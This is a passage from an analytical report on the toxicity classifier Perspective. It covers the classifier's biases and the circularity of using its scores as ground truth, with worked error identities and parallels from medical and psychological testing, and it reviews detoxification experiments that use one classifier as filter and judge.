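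Posts that criticised antisemitism scored higher than posts that endorsed it on every attribute tested except threat. This comparison partly reflects differences between the platforms, since most of the critical posts came from Twitter and nearly all the relevant Telegram posts endorsed antisemitism. The German for "The Holocaust did not happen" scored 0.13 for toxicity, while a sentence calling the Holocaust unique in its contempt for humanity scored 0.79. A dataset that used these scores as labels would treat the sentence denying the Holocaust as harmless and the one condemning it as toxic.

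Mihaljević and Steffen also edited 89 explicitly antisemitic posts and counted how many scored above 0.5 for toxicity:

| Version of the posts | Posts above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Original | 69 |
| "Jew" and related words replaced by "Zionist" | 59 |
| "Jew" and related words replaced by "Globalist" | 49 |
| Original with "#Juden" ("#Jews") added at the end | 73 |

Identity terms that cause false alarms in harmless posts also help Perspective detect real antisemitism, and writers can avoid detection by using code words instead. When Mihaljević and Steffen added "#Juden" to all 679 posts that expressed or discussed antisemitism, the share scoring above 0.5 rose from 49% to 68%.

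The hashtag had almost no effect on posts longer than 2,000 characters. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect weakens with length, but Perspective has a 501-character limit and probably never processed the hashtag in those posts.

*Lost in Moderation* found that the services often missed hate against Asian, Latino and disabled people. The auditors suggest that the training data contains too few examples of such hate. That would fit the low scores for neutral Latino and Asian terms, because a model trained on few insults containing a group's name will not learn to associate that name with toxicity.

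The groups for which Perspective performs worst also depend on the test data. On Jigsaw's Civil Comments data, Perspective was best at separating toxic from harmless comments when they were about Latino people, scoring 98% on a measure where 50% is chance. On ToxiGen, its lowest score, 72%, was for statements about Latino people. The Civil Comments figure is based on only 130 comments about this group, and the ToxiGen statements are mostly implicit, so neither result shows how well Perspective handles comments about Latino people in general.

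*HateDay* avoids some of these problems because it uses random tweets. Three annotators labelled each of 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. The researchers then measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. These are Perspective's results for tweets from four countries where English is the main language on Twitter:

| Country | Hateful tweets | Average precision |
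|---|---|---|
| India | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| United States | 0.5% | 12.3% |
| Kenya | 0.2% | 9.1% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 8.6% |

Perspective's average precision is far higher in India than in the United States, but much of the gap may come from hate being more common in the Indian tweets, rather than from how well Perspective understands each country's English. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of hateful tweets, and Perspective did roughly 25 times better than that in both countries. The Kenyan figure is very uncertain because it rests on 31 hateful tweets.

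*HateDay* examined the hateful tweets that the best classifier ranked too low in each of its 12 samples, one for each language or country. Perspective was the best classifier in all but two samples. Political hate was overrepresented among these tweets in 10 samples and gender-based hate in 7, while religious hate was underrepresented in 10. Labels from these classifiers would therefore tend to understate political hate compared with religious hate.

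A difference in definition may explain part of this. *HateDay* counts "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, but a model trained to detect attacks on someone's identity may not treat a political party as an identity.

### Do the biases come from the raters or the model?

A classifier can learn a bias from its raters or introduce one itself. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of group A's harmless posts and 15% of group B's. If the raters would have marked 4% of group A's harmless posts and 10% of group B's as toxic, six points of the ten-point gap would come from the raters and four from the classifier. An outsider who can only query the classifier can measure the gap but cannot tell how much of it comes from each source.

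There are clues to the source of some biases. In the tweets from German-speaking countries, Nogara and colleagues found that ten scores, identical to eight decimal places, accounted for more than 10% of all results, or over 70,000 tweets. Scores for other languages did not cluster like this, and neither particular words nor letters such as "ä" explained the pattern. Raters' opinions of German comments could hardly have produced it, so the cause is probably the model itself, though the raters may have contributed to the higher average score.

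When a classifier misses antisemitism, the error seems to come at least partly from the people who rated its training data. In Jigsaw's published Wikipedia data, Mihaljević and Steffen found a comment about "occultist blood suckers" that accuses "zionists" of wanting a world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers gave it an average toxicity of 0.33. A model that learned this label perfectly would give the comment a low score.

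Labels also depend on who the raters are. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the odds of calling a random comment toxic were 1.84 times as high for participants who considered religion very important as for those who considered it unimportant, with other traits held constant. If the less religious participants called 20% of comments toxic, the very religious ones would call about 32% toxic. The odds were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. Hiring different raters could therefore change the labels, and the model trained on them, even if the comments and instructions stayed the same.

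Outsiders cannot trace most of Perspective's biases this way. Hartmann and colleagues write that Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the over-flagging of dialect comes from the annotators, their instructions or the texts they saw. The remedy depends on the cause. Adding harmless posts in African-American English to the training data would help if the model had seen too few of them, but not if the annotators marked such posts as toxic.

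## Why circular labels fail as ground truth

A labeller's errors are hardest to notice when researchers use its labels to test a system that makes the same errors, because each shared mistake counts as a correct answer. This problem, called circularity, can arise even if nobody tests a classifier on its own output.

### How a test becomes circular

Circularity is plainest when a classifier is tested on its own labels. If Perspective labels every text that scores above 0.5 as toxic and is then tested against those labels at the same threshold, its precision and recall will be perfect, whatever the texts contain. Partial circularity is easier to overlook. If the ToxicChat team had included the messages they presumed harmless in their tests, thousands of Perspective's classifications would have counted as correct without anyone checking them. Circularity can also guarantee failure, as it did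 for Han and Tsvetkov's "veiled" posts, which they had chosen for their low scores.

The circularity is less obvious when developers train a system on a classifier's labels and then test it on more labels from the same classifier. They normally test on new texts, which shows whether the system has merely memorised its training data. But the new labels contain the same kinds of mistakes as the training labels, so the score measures how well the system imitates the classifier.

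Two systems can also share mistakes without either having learned from the other. If Jigsaw's raters overlooked an antisemitic code word, both Perspective and Detoxify could learn to overlook it, and using one to confirm the other would repeat the raters' mistake.

Human-labelled benchmarks can be circular too. Hartmann and colleagues point out that when a benchmark is about toxicity, its labels usually come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data. A good result then shows that Perspective follows the scheme, but not that the scheme captures toxicity. The test is still worth running because it can reveal where the model departs from its raters, although it can't detect the raters' own mistakes.

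### Counting shared errors

The labeller makes errors, and the system under test makes some of the same ones. A circular test counts these shared errors as successes, so the system scores better than if it had made the same number of errors on other texts. If it shares enough of the labeller's errors, its score overstates its quality, and it can outrank a more accurate system.

For yes-or-no labels, the size of the effect follows from a simple identity. Let $e_S$ be the share of texts on which the system is wrong, $e_L$ the share on which the labeller is wrong, and $b$ the share on which both are wrong. If both are wrong about a text, they give the same answer, because only one wrong answer is available. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. The system alone is wrong on a share $e_S - b$ of the texts, and the labeller alone on a share $e_L - b$, so the measured error $d$ is

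$$d = e_S + e_L - 2b$$

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 texts, of which 200 are toxic, and the labeller flags 140 of the toxic texts and 60 of the harmless ones. It also misses 60 toxic texts, so it is wrong on 120 texts in total, or 12%. We then use its labels to test an exact copy of the labeller, a perfect detector, and an "independent" detector. The independent detector is as accurate as the labeller, but its chance of missing a toxic text or flagging a harmless one does not depend on how the labeller classified that text.

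| | True errors | Errors shared with the labeller | Measured errors | F1 against the labels | F1 against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the labeller | 120 | 120 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Perfect detector | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Independent detector | 120 | 22.5 | 195 | 0.51 | 0.70 |

On average, the independent detector misses 18 (30%) of the 60 toxic texts that the labeller missed and wrongly flags 4.5 (7.5%) of the 60 harmless texts that the labeller flagged, for a total of 22.5.

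Scored against these labels, the copy ranks above the perfect detector. The copy and the independent detector are equally accurate, but the copy's F1 is too high and the independent detector's is too low. By the identity, a system's measured error is lower than its true error only if $2b > e_L$, meaning it repeats more than half of the labeller's errors, so sharing just a few of them is not enough to inflate its score.

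The condition for a reversed ranking is similar. If system A makes more errors than system B, A still gets the better measured accuracy when

$$e_A - e_B < 2(b_A - b_B)$$

The number of extra true errors A makes must be less than twice the number of extra errors it shares with the labeller. The copy meets this condition because it makes 120 more errors than the perfect detector and shares 120 more with the labeller, and 120 is less than 240.

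This can mislead developers as well as readers of a ranking. Correcting an error that the system shares with the labeller removes one true error but adds one measured error. A developer who always keeps the version with the best measured score will tend to discard such improvements.

The copy's advantage grows when toxicity is rare. If only 20 of the 1,000 texts are toxic and the labeller's error rates stay the same, the copy still gets an F1 of 1.0, while the perfect detector falls to 0.26. The independent detector still finds 70% of the toxic texts, but its measured recall drops from 51% to 17.5% because most of the texts labelled toxic are now false positives.

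Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, found the same general effect in simulations. When the ground truth contains errors, recall depends on how common the positive class is, though researchers often assume it doesn't. Foody also shows that a classifier no better than a coin toss can score fairly high on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which some researchers recommend because it supposedly rewards only good performance on both classes.

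### When the errors are independent

All ground truth contains some errors, including labels made by people. Researchers can still use it to compare systems if the labeller's errors are unrelated to the systems' errors.

Suppose the labeller has the same chance $e_L$ of being wrong on every text, whether or not the system is right about it. The share of texts on which both are wrong is then $e_S e_L$, and the identity becomes

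$$d = e_L + (1 - 2e_L)\,e_S$$

If the labeller is wrong on fewer than half of the texts, $1 - 2e_L$ is positive, so a system with more true errors also has more measured errors. The test therefore still ranks systems correctly by accuracy, although their scores are wrong. If the labeller errs on 12% of texts, a perfect system appears to err on 12%, and a true gap of 10 percentage points between two systems shrinks to 7.6. Detecting the smaller gap reliably requires a test set with more texts.

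It is a strong assumption that errors are equally likely on every text. In the worked example, the labeller is wrong on 30% of toxic texts but only 7.5% of harmless ones. Even if its errors are otherwise unrelated to the system's, some of the system's mistakes will raise the measured error count more than others. A missed toxic text is counted as an error 70% of the time, but a correctly identified one is also counted as an error 30% of the time, so each miss adds an average of 0.4 measured errors. By the same calculation, each false alarm adds 0.85.

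This can be enough to reverse a ranking. Say one system misses 100 toxic texts and raises no false alarms, while another misses 20 and raises 50. The first makes 100 true errors and the second only 70, but when measured against the labels, the first averages 160 errors and the second 170.5. Measured F1 would still rank the second system higher, at 0.60 against 0.47, so whether the ranking reverses also depends on the metric.

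It is often unrealistic to assume that classifiers make independent errors, since a text that is hard for one, such as an ironic comment, tends to be hard for others. Medical researchers have the same problem when they judge a diagnostic test against another imperfect test. In *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2013), Kohn, Carpenter and Newman consider correlated errors the more common case, because both tests can easily miss mild or early disease.

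A moderate correlation between two tests' misses can raise measured recall well above its true value. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which a test that finds 80% of cases is judged against one that finds half of them and raises no false alarms. If the tests' misses are independent, the measured recall is the correct 80%. If the misses have a correlation of 0.4 among patients who have the disease, the measured recall rises to 96%.

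An imperfect ground truth can distort comparisons between tests less than it distorts the scores of single tests. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, it often caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests. The bias was strong only when one test's errors correlated strongly with those in the ground truth and the other's did not.

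For toxicity, this suggests that Perspective's labels might rank two systems fairly if both learned from Jigsaw's data and share its errors to a similar degree. Both scores could be too high, but the difference between them would be more trustworthy. The labels are much less suitable for comparing such a system with one trained on other data.

Researchers also cannot rely on standard statistical corrections to repair the scores. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several methods for correcting errors in the ground truth. The methods were designed for errors that are independent of the test's errors, and all of them performed poorly when the two were correlated.

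### Does high agreement with people help?

Researchers often defend a labeller by showing that it usually agrees with people. This agreement is relevant, but when two systems are ranked by accuracy, only the texts they classify differently affect the ranking, because both systems get the same mark on all the others.

Suppose two systems give the same answer on 900 of 1,000 texts. Of the remaining 100, system A classifies 60 correctly and system B the other 40. The labeller is wrong on only 30 texts, but all 30 are implicitly toxic texts that A detects and B misses. When the systems are scored against its labels, A gets 30 of the disputed texts right and B gets 70, so the ranking is reversed even though the labeller is correct on 97% of all texts.

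Gehman and colleagues' hand check of Perspective gives only modest support for using it to compare language models, because they measured agreement on all the sampled texts rather than only on those where two models would be judged differently. To defend a ranking, researchers need evidence that the labeller is accurate on the texts where the judgements differ.

Agreement between classifiers is even weaker evidence. *Why So Toxic?* (Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2022) used Perspective to measure how often chatbots give toxic replies, and checked it against people and other classifiers. Three of the researchers labelled 950 sentences from chatbot conversations and took the majority vote as the ground truth. The other classifiers were ToxicBert (one of the Detoxify models) and a "dialogue safety classifier" made for chatbots.

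| Classifier | Agreement with Perspective | Precision against people | Recall against people | F1 against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | – | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| ToxicBert | 96.1% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | 78.9% | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the last recall as 0.21, but 0.27 fits the F1 better.)

Judged by people, about half of Perspective's flags were wrong, and it missed about a third of the toxic sentences. Someone who saw only the 96.1% might conclude that Perspective and ToxicBert were both very accurate.

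Si and colleagues also report 92.9% agreement between the human labels and Perspective's scores, which is compatible with an F1 of 0.58 if few of the sentences were toxic.

The identity gives a rough idea of how many errors the two similar classifiers shared. If 10% of the sentences were toxic, the precision and recall figures imply that Perspective was wrong on 9.3% of sentences and ToxicBert on 12.1%. Since they disagreed on only 3.9%, both must have been wrong on about 8.7%, so ToxicBert repeated roughly 94% of Perspective's errors. If 5% were toxic, it repeated about 73% of them. This assumes that both comparisons used the same sentences, which Si and colleagues do not specify.

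Their figures also seem to show a real reversal. ToxicBert would be far more accurate than the dialogue safety classifier if Perspective's verdicts were the ground truth. Judged against people's verdicts, however, ToxicBert made about 121 errors for every 100 toxic sentences, while the dialogue safety classifier made about 81. Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a rule that flagged nothing would have made only 100 errors, and ToxicBert stays ahead on F1. Even so, anyone who used Perspective's labels to find the classifier with the fewest errors would have chosen the wrong one.

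The human labels had weaknesses too. The three raters were members of the research team, and their agreement was good but not excellent (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect), so some of Perspective's apparent errors may have been correct. The sample may also have been unusually hard for Perspective, because some of the sentences came from a text generator that the team had trained on messages with low Perspective scores.

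Si and colleagues judged Perspective accurate enough for their purposes, but they also reported their main results using the dialogue safety classifier. That was a better safeguard than adding ToxicBert would have been, because ToxicBert rarely disagrees with Perspective and so would have revealed few of Perspective's mistakes.

### Incorporation bias in medicine

Medical researchers call the most direct form of circularity incorporation bias. It arises when the result of a diagnostic test helps determine who counts as having the disease. This raises the test's measured recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and its measured specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the test clears.

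Kohn and colleagues describe a study that reported how well troponin T, a protein in the blood, predicts major cardiac events. These events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised level of troponin T, so the result for troponin T was partly true by definition. The researchers were mainly interested in a different blood test.

Police research has an even closer parallel to a classifier tested on its own labels. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* criticises three studies of how well officers recognise drug impairment. All three used the standard field sobriety test to decide who was impaired, even though that test was part of the method being examined.

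The bias can also reach the ground truth through human judgement. In another study that Kohn and colleagues discuss, two cardiologists decided which patients had acute heart failure. They did not know the result of the blood test being evaluated, but they did see chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray turned out to be the best clinical predictor of heart failure, which shows only that the cardiologists had relied on the X-rays. Human toxicity labels could be biased in the same way if annotators see a classifier's score before they judge a text.

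A biased study can still be informative if the direction of the bias is known. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, give the example of scans for detecting faults in brain shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the skull. The ground truth was the neurosurgeon's decision to operate, and the neurosurgeon had seen the scans. This should have made the scans look more accurate than they were, but they still performed poorly, so their true accuracy was probably even lower than the study found. Worster and Carpenter conclude that incorporation bias matters most when results look excellent.

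The same reasoning applies to Perspective's very low recall in the ToxicChat test. The test left out low-scoring messages. Perspective would have missed any toxic ones among them, so including those could only have lowered its recall further.

A poor score can be hard to interpret, because labeller errors that are unrelated to the system's errors usually make the system look worse than it is. The perfect detector in the worked example had an F1 of only 0.70 against the labels, and someone who assumed that all circular scores were too high would have rejected it.

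Tests can also share errors when neither contributes to the other's result. Kohn and colleagues describe a study of 212 patients with a severe cough, of whom 27 had whooping cough according to a combination of three tests. Bacterial culture, the traditional standard, found eight of the 27. PCR, a genetic test, found ten, and five patients were positive on both. PCR's true recall was therefore 37% (10 of 27), but measured against culture it appeared to be 62.5% (five of eight).

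The identity holds here too. PCR missed 17 patients and culture missed 19, including 14 whom both tests missed. Measured against culture, PCR appears to make 17 + 19 − 28 = 8 errors instead of 17. The sample is too small to show how strongly the two tests' misses are correlated in general. If the misses were independent, about three patients would be expected to test positive on both. Five did, but the difference could be chance.

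*Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026), a review of dental AI, separates these mechanisms. It examined 44 studies of systems that look for inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the ground truth was a human reading of the same image the system received, and in one the source of the ground truth was unclear. If the image does not show the disease, both the human and the system will miss it. This is not incorporation bias, because none of the studies used the system's own output as a label.

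One family of commercial systems for reading X-rays had a recall of 92.3% in one study, when judged against people who read the same X-rays, and 47.9% in another, when judged against experts who read separate 3D scans. The studies also differed in size, design and patients, so the choice of ground truth may explain only part of the gap.

Alkhattab and Bokhary also calculate what a high score would mean for a system that simply reproduces its human labels. Suppose people find a share $r$ of the real cases, and the system flags a share $a$ of the images that people flagged and a share $f$ of those that they did not. If the system's verdict depends on the disease only through the human label, its true recall is

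$$ar + f(1 - r)$$

If readers find 27% of cases, a system with a measured recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2% has a true recall of only 26%. The same calculation applies to a toxicity system trained on another classifier's labels. If the labeller finds 70% of toxic texts, a system with the same measured recall and false alarm rate has a true recall of about 64%. A real system could do better if it learned to recognise toxic texts that the labeller missed, or worse if it had particular trouble with those texts, and the labels alone cannot show which.

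Hiding the system's output from human readers prevents incorporation bias, but the readers and the system may still rely on the same information. Alkhattab and Bokhary therefore recommend a ground truth based on information that the system did not receive. Jigsaw's raters had no such information, because they saw each comment without its context, which Perspective does not receive either.

### Criterion contamination in psychology

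Psychologists who study hiring have long worried about the same problem, which they call criterion contamination. The criterion is the outcome that a test should predict, such as job performance. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), gives the example of a supervisor who learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates the employee's decisions. If knowing the test score raises the rating, the test will appear to predict good decisions even if it does not.

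SIOP lists contamination as one of four faults in a criterion, adapting a 1950 paper by Hubert Brogden and Erwin Taylor. Contamination is the presence of any irrelevant element in the criterion, not only the test score. Deficiency is the absence of a relevant element. The other two faults are unequal units on the scale and badly chosen weights for the criterion's parts.

Labels from a toxicity classifier can easily be both contaminated, by counting harmless swearing as toxic, and deficient, by missing implicit hate. These errors favour a system under test only if it shares them. A system that also labels harmless swearing as toxic will gain points, while one that correctly labels it as non-toxic will lose them.

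Dementia research shows that labels can remain circular even when the test being evaluated was not used to produce them. Kwak (2025), in *Rethinking neuropsychological test validity in dementia assessment*, notes that the standard diagnostic criteria require objective evidence of cognitive decline. Doctors therefore rely on test results to make a diagnosis, and a study that then checks the tests against the diagnosis risks circular reasoning. Withholding one test's results from the doctors does not fully solve this, because they may use other tests with similar tasks. Similarly, Perspective and Detoxify can make the same mistakes even if neither has access to the other's scores.

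Kwak suggests checking whether a test predicts later impairment, which is less open to contamination than a diagnosis made at the same time. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity mentions people leaving a discussion, so researchers could check whether more people leave after high-scoring comments than after low-scoring ones. Perspective might do badly, given the evidence that toxic content sometimes keeps people on a platform, but the result would not depend on Perspective's own labels or its raters' guesses.

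### What if toxicity simply is the score?

Everything so far assumes that texts can be toxic whether or not a classifier flags them. An operationalist would reject this, holding that a concept means only the procedure for measuring it. If toxicity is defined as whatever Perspective scores above a threshold, the labels cannot be wrong, so the copy in the worked example is perfect and the supposedly perfect detector is mediocre.

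A limited form of this position is reasonable. If a researcher reports that one chatbot's replies receive lower Perspective scores than another's, the scores fully support the claim. Similarly, Alkhattab and Bokhary accept human readings of a dental X-ray as adequate ground truth for a system that claims only to find the dark areas an expert would mark on the same X-ray. The problem starts when researchers report agreement with the expert as detection of disease.

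Taken further, operationalism rules out many claims that researchers want to make. Perspective could not miss implicit hate or score harmless German texts too high, because there would be no toxicity apart from its scores. Jigsaw could not have made Perspective more accurate by replacing the model, only changed what "toxic" means. Two studies could not contradict each other about how toxic a forum is if one used Perspective and the other used OpenAI's endpoint, or if both used Perspective with different thresholds. Researchers would also need separate evidence that toxicity, in this sense, harms anyone.

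According to Hartmann and colleagues, the field drifted into something like this position as its working definition of toxicity became one system's decision threshold. Yet researchers kept publishing studies of Perspective's biases and misses, which make sense only if toxicity is more than a Perspective score. Jigsaw's own definition also refers to how people react to a comment, not to its model's output. And once Perspective closes, anyone who consistently defines toxicity by its scores will have no way to find out whether a new comment is toxic.

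## The same classifier as filter, training signal and judge

Developers can use the same toxicity classifier to filter a language model's training data, provide a signal during training, and evaluate the model's output. Abuse that the classifier misses then stays in the data, goes unpenalised during training, and counts as safe in the evaluation. Harmless text that it flags is removed from the data, and a model that has learned to avoid such text scores better. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this hides Perspective's errors in both the training data and the evaluation.

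Several teams that built such loops also had people read the outputs, so it is possible to check how much of the measured improvement was real.

### Two metrics based on 25 outputs

Most of these experiments use RealToxicityPrompts, whose sentences were sampled by Perspective score, and its two metrics. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, usually up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher.

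Both metrics depend on the worst of 25 outputs, so they are much higher than the corresponding figures for single outputs. If every continuation has the same independent chance $q$ of reaching 0.5, the toxicity probability is

$$1-(1-q)^{25}$$

With $q$ at 1%, this comes to 22%. False alarms add up in the same way, so a model that never writes anything toxic will still score 22% if Perspective wrongly flags 1% of its continuations.

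### Filtering the training text

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They scored the documents with Perspective and removed those scoring above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection respectively. They deliberately used the same classifier as filter and judge, choosing Perspective as the filter because it "most closely matches the target in automatic evaluation".

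The thresholds are very low. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so fewer than 1% of the documents discarded at the strictest threshold scored that high. Welbl and colleagues warn that such filters remove text the classifier is uncertain about, and that Jigsaw's work on reducing bias focused on higher scores.

They also tried two methods that leave the training text unchanged. The first is an output filter. The model generates up to four continuations, and the filter returns the first one that a separate classifier scores below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none qualifies. They built this classifier by training BERT on Civil Comments, to avoid using Perspective as both filter and judge. Jigsaw released those comments with human toxicity labels, so the classifier could still make some of the same mistakes as Perspective. The second method, PPLM, adjusts the model's internal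 state as it generates text, using a small classifier also trained on Jigsaw data.

These are the toxicity probabilities, as judged by Perspective:

| Method | Documents kept | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 100% | 31% | 5% |
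| PPLM | 100% | 76% | 25% |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 22% | 8% | 1% |
| All three methods | 22% | 8% | 1% |

The output filter lowered the scores more than the strictest training filter did, although it didn't use Perspective directly. It may work better because it acts on the finished text, or because it shares an origin with Perspective. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

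Some of the remaining flags came from the way the test cuts off text. Stopping after 20 tokens can cut a longer word off at "ass", which may trigger a false alarm. When Welbl and colleagues allowed up to 100 tokens and removed incomplete sentences, the unfiltered model's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 44% to 37%, and the most strictly filtered model's fell from 17% to 4%. The filter therefore appeared to reduce toxicity probability ninefold rather than 2.6-fold, although neither model had changed.

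### Did people see the same improvement?

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. The raters judged whether the continuation added toxicity to the prompt, using a version of Jigsaw's instructions. High scores had become rare, so the team included extra high-scoring texts and weighted the ratings to correct for this.

Human-rated toxicity also fell, broadly in step with Perspective's scores. This is good evidence that the methods reduced toxicity and did not merely lower one classifier's scores. It is weaker evidence that they reduced abuse Perspective misses, because only about 105 of the 300 texts in each setting came from the lowest quarter of Perspective's scale, where most of a detoxified model's output lies. If 2% of such texts were toxic, raters would find about two on average. The raters also followed Jigsaw's scheme, so their ratings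 could not reveal a fault in it.

The picture was different among continuations that scored above 0.75. After strong detoxification, people judged most of them harmless. Of the outputs from the most strictly filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". (For the combination of all three methods, only three of the rated samples were in the top quarter of the scale, so that result means little on its own.)

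These findings are compatible. Suppose 50 toxic and 10 harmless continuations out of 1,000 from the original model get high scores, and after detoxification only 4 toxic and 8 harmless ones do. Two thirds of the remaining high scores are false alarms, but toxic text has fallen by 92%. High scores have fallen by only 80%, so in this example the classifier understates the improvement.

Any judge that raises some false alarms would produce this result, whether or not it was also the filter. The problem arises if developers keep trying to lower the scores. They could cut the 12 high scores to four by removing only harmless continuations, and Perspective would record a threefold improvement. Welbl and colleagues say it is unclear whether lowering the scores further would make the text less toxic to people or only worsen the side effects.

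Perspective's scores and human ratings also differed when the prompts were tweets. Perspective put the filtered model's toxicity probability at 22% for tweets in African-American English and 14% for tweets in "White-Aligned English". Human raters gave the continuations average toxicities of 0.02 and 0.04. With 100 samples per setting and standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04, the human ratings cannot rule out a modest difference between dialects, but they do not support the gap that Perspective reported.

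### What else the filter removes

Toxicity scores don't measure how well a model predicts text, so Welbl and colleagues measured its loss, which is higher when prediction is worse. The strictest filter raised loss per token by 0.17 on C4 documents that scored below 0.1 for toxicity, and by 0.9 on those that scored 0.5 or more. An increase of 0.9 means that the model typically gave each token about 41% of its former probability.

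The filter is meant to make the model worse at predicting toxic text, but it also made the model worse at other things. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well. Afterwards it did worse on sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had been the easiest to predict, but their loss increased the most. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which the model already predicted less well, than for tweets in White-Aligned English. General ability fell too. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word from its wider context, dropped from 50.1% to 34.9%. An unfiltered model less than a third the size scored 41.9%.

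Loss may not reveal such damage when the filter acts on outputs. If every text has at least a 1% chance of passing an output filter, the filter can reduce the probability of any text by at most a factor of 100. This adds at most $\ln(100)/100$, or about 0.05, to the loss per token of a 100-token text. A filter could therefore block 99% of texts about women and barely change the loss per token. A small difference in loss does not rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

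Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar damage from methods that steer or retrain a finished model. They applied four methods to GPT-2, all using human labels from Civil Comments, and measured perplexity, another measure that rises as prediction gets worse. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-Aligned English and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities. With GeDi, which steers the model using a second, smaller one, the gap between dialects grew with the strength of the steering. Without steering, perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on White-Aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high. GeDi's default strength is 30, but the researchers used 0.3 for their main perplexity comparison because 30 made perplexity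 nearly infinite.

The comparison between dialects is fairly well controlled, because each tweet in one had an equivalent in the other. The difference also appeared when crowdworkers compared GeDi's continuations with ordinary GPT-2's. They judged GeDi's more relevant only half as often for African-American English prompts as for prompts in the other dialect.

The comparison for identity mentions may understate the harm. Xu and colleagues used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from that test set, which probably also removed harmless tweets that Perspective wrongly flagged. Those are the tweets that detoxification is most likely to affect.

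Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues for the claim that filtering with Perspective removes minority groups' writing from training corpora. Xu and colleagues did not test this, because their methods learned from human labels and worked on an existing model. Welbl and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence.

### Filtering at ordinary thresholds

Welbl and colleagues' strictest filter discarded most of the training text, so it may exaggerate the cost of milder ones. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested higher thresholds on a version of C4, again with models of about 1.5 billion parameters. They also tried an "inverse" filter, which removes the documents with the lowest toxicity scores. The last column gives the average change in performance on question-answering tasks:

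| Documents removed | Documents kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 0 |
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |

Longpre and colleagues note that the losses may simply reflect having less text to train on. Quantity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since results improved when the inverse filter removed 8% of the documents. But the differences are small, and each row describes a single trained model.

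Stricter filtering also led to less toxic output, but that result is circular because Perspective graded the output. It also made the models worse at recognising toxicity after further training on datasets such as ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames. Perspective did not supply those labels, so this result is not circular. The inverse filter gave the best result on every such dataset. A developer who looked only at Perspective's grades would have chosen the strictest filter and missed that it made the model worse at detecting abuse.

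Longpre and colleagues write that they have no ground truth for their labels, and that "toxic" in their paper means only that a document triggered the classifier.

The same Perspective threshold can remove very different shares of text in different experiments. Longpre and colleagues' filter removed 24% of documents from C4 at a threshold of 0.5, while Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 scored that high. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its usual "bad words" filter, but this can hardly explain a fortyfold difference, because only 4.3% of GPT-2's training documents scored 0.5 or more. The teams may have handled long documents differently, or Perspective may have changed between the experiments. Describing a filter therefore requires both its threshold and the share of text it removed.

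### Did DExperts learn from Perspective's labels?

Hartmann and colleagues' account of DExperts, a method for steering a language model as it generates text, differs from the original paper. They present it as an example of a closed loop in which Perspective produced the training labels and then scored the result.

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, trained two helper models, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. When the main model chooses its next token, DExperts multiplies the probability of each candidate by a factor that depends on the helpers:

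$$\tilde P \propto P\left(\frac{P^{+}}{P^{-}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $P$ is the main model's probability for the token, $P^{+}$ is the expert's, $P^{-}$ is the anti-expert's, and $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. Suppose the expert gives an insult a probability of 2% and the anti-expert 8%. The ratio of expert to anti-expert is a quarter, so with $\alpha$ at 2, the value used in the paper, the insult's original probability is multiplied by a sixteenth before rescaling.

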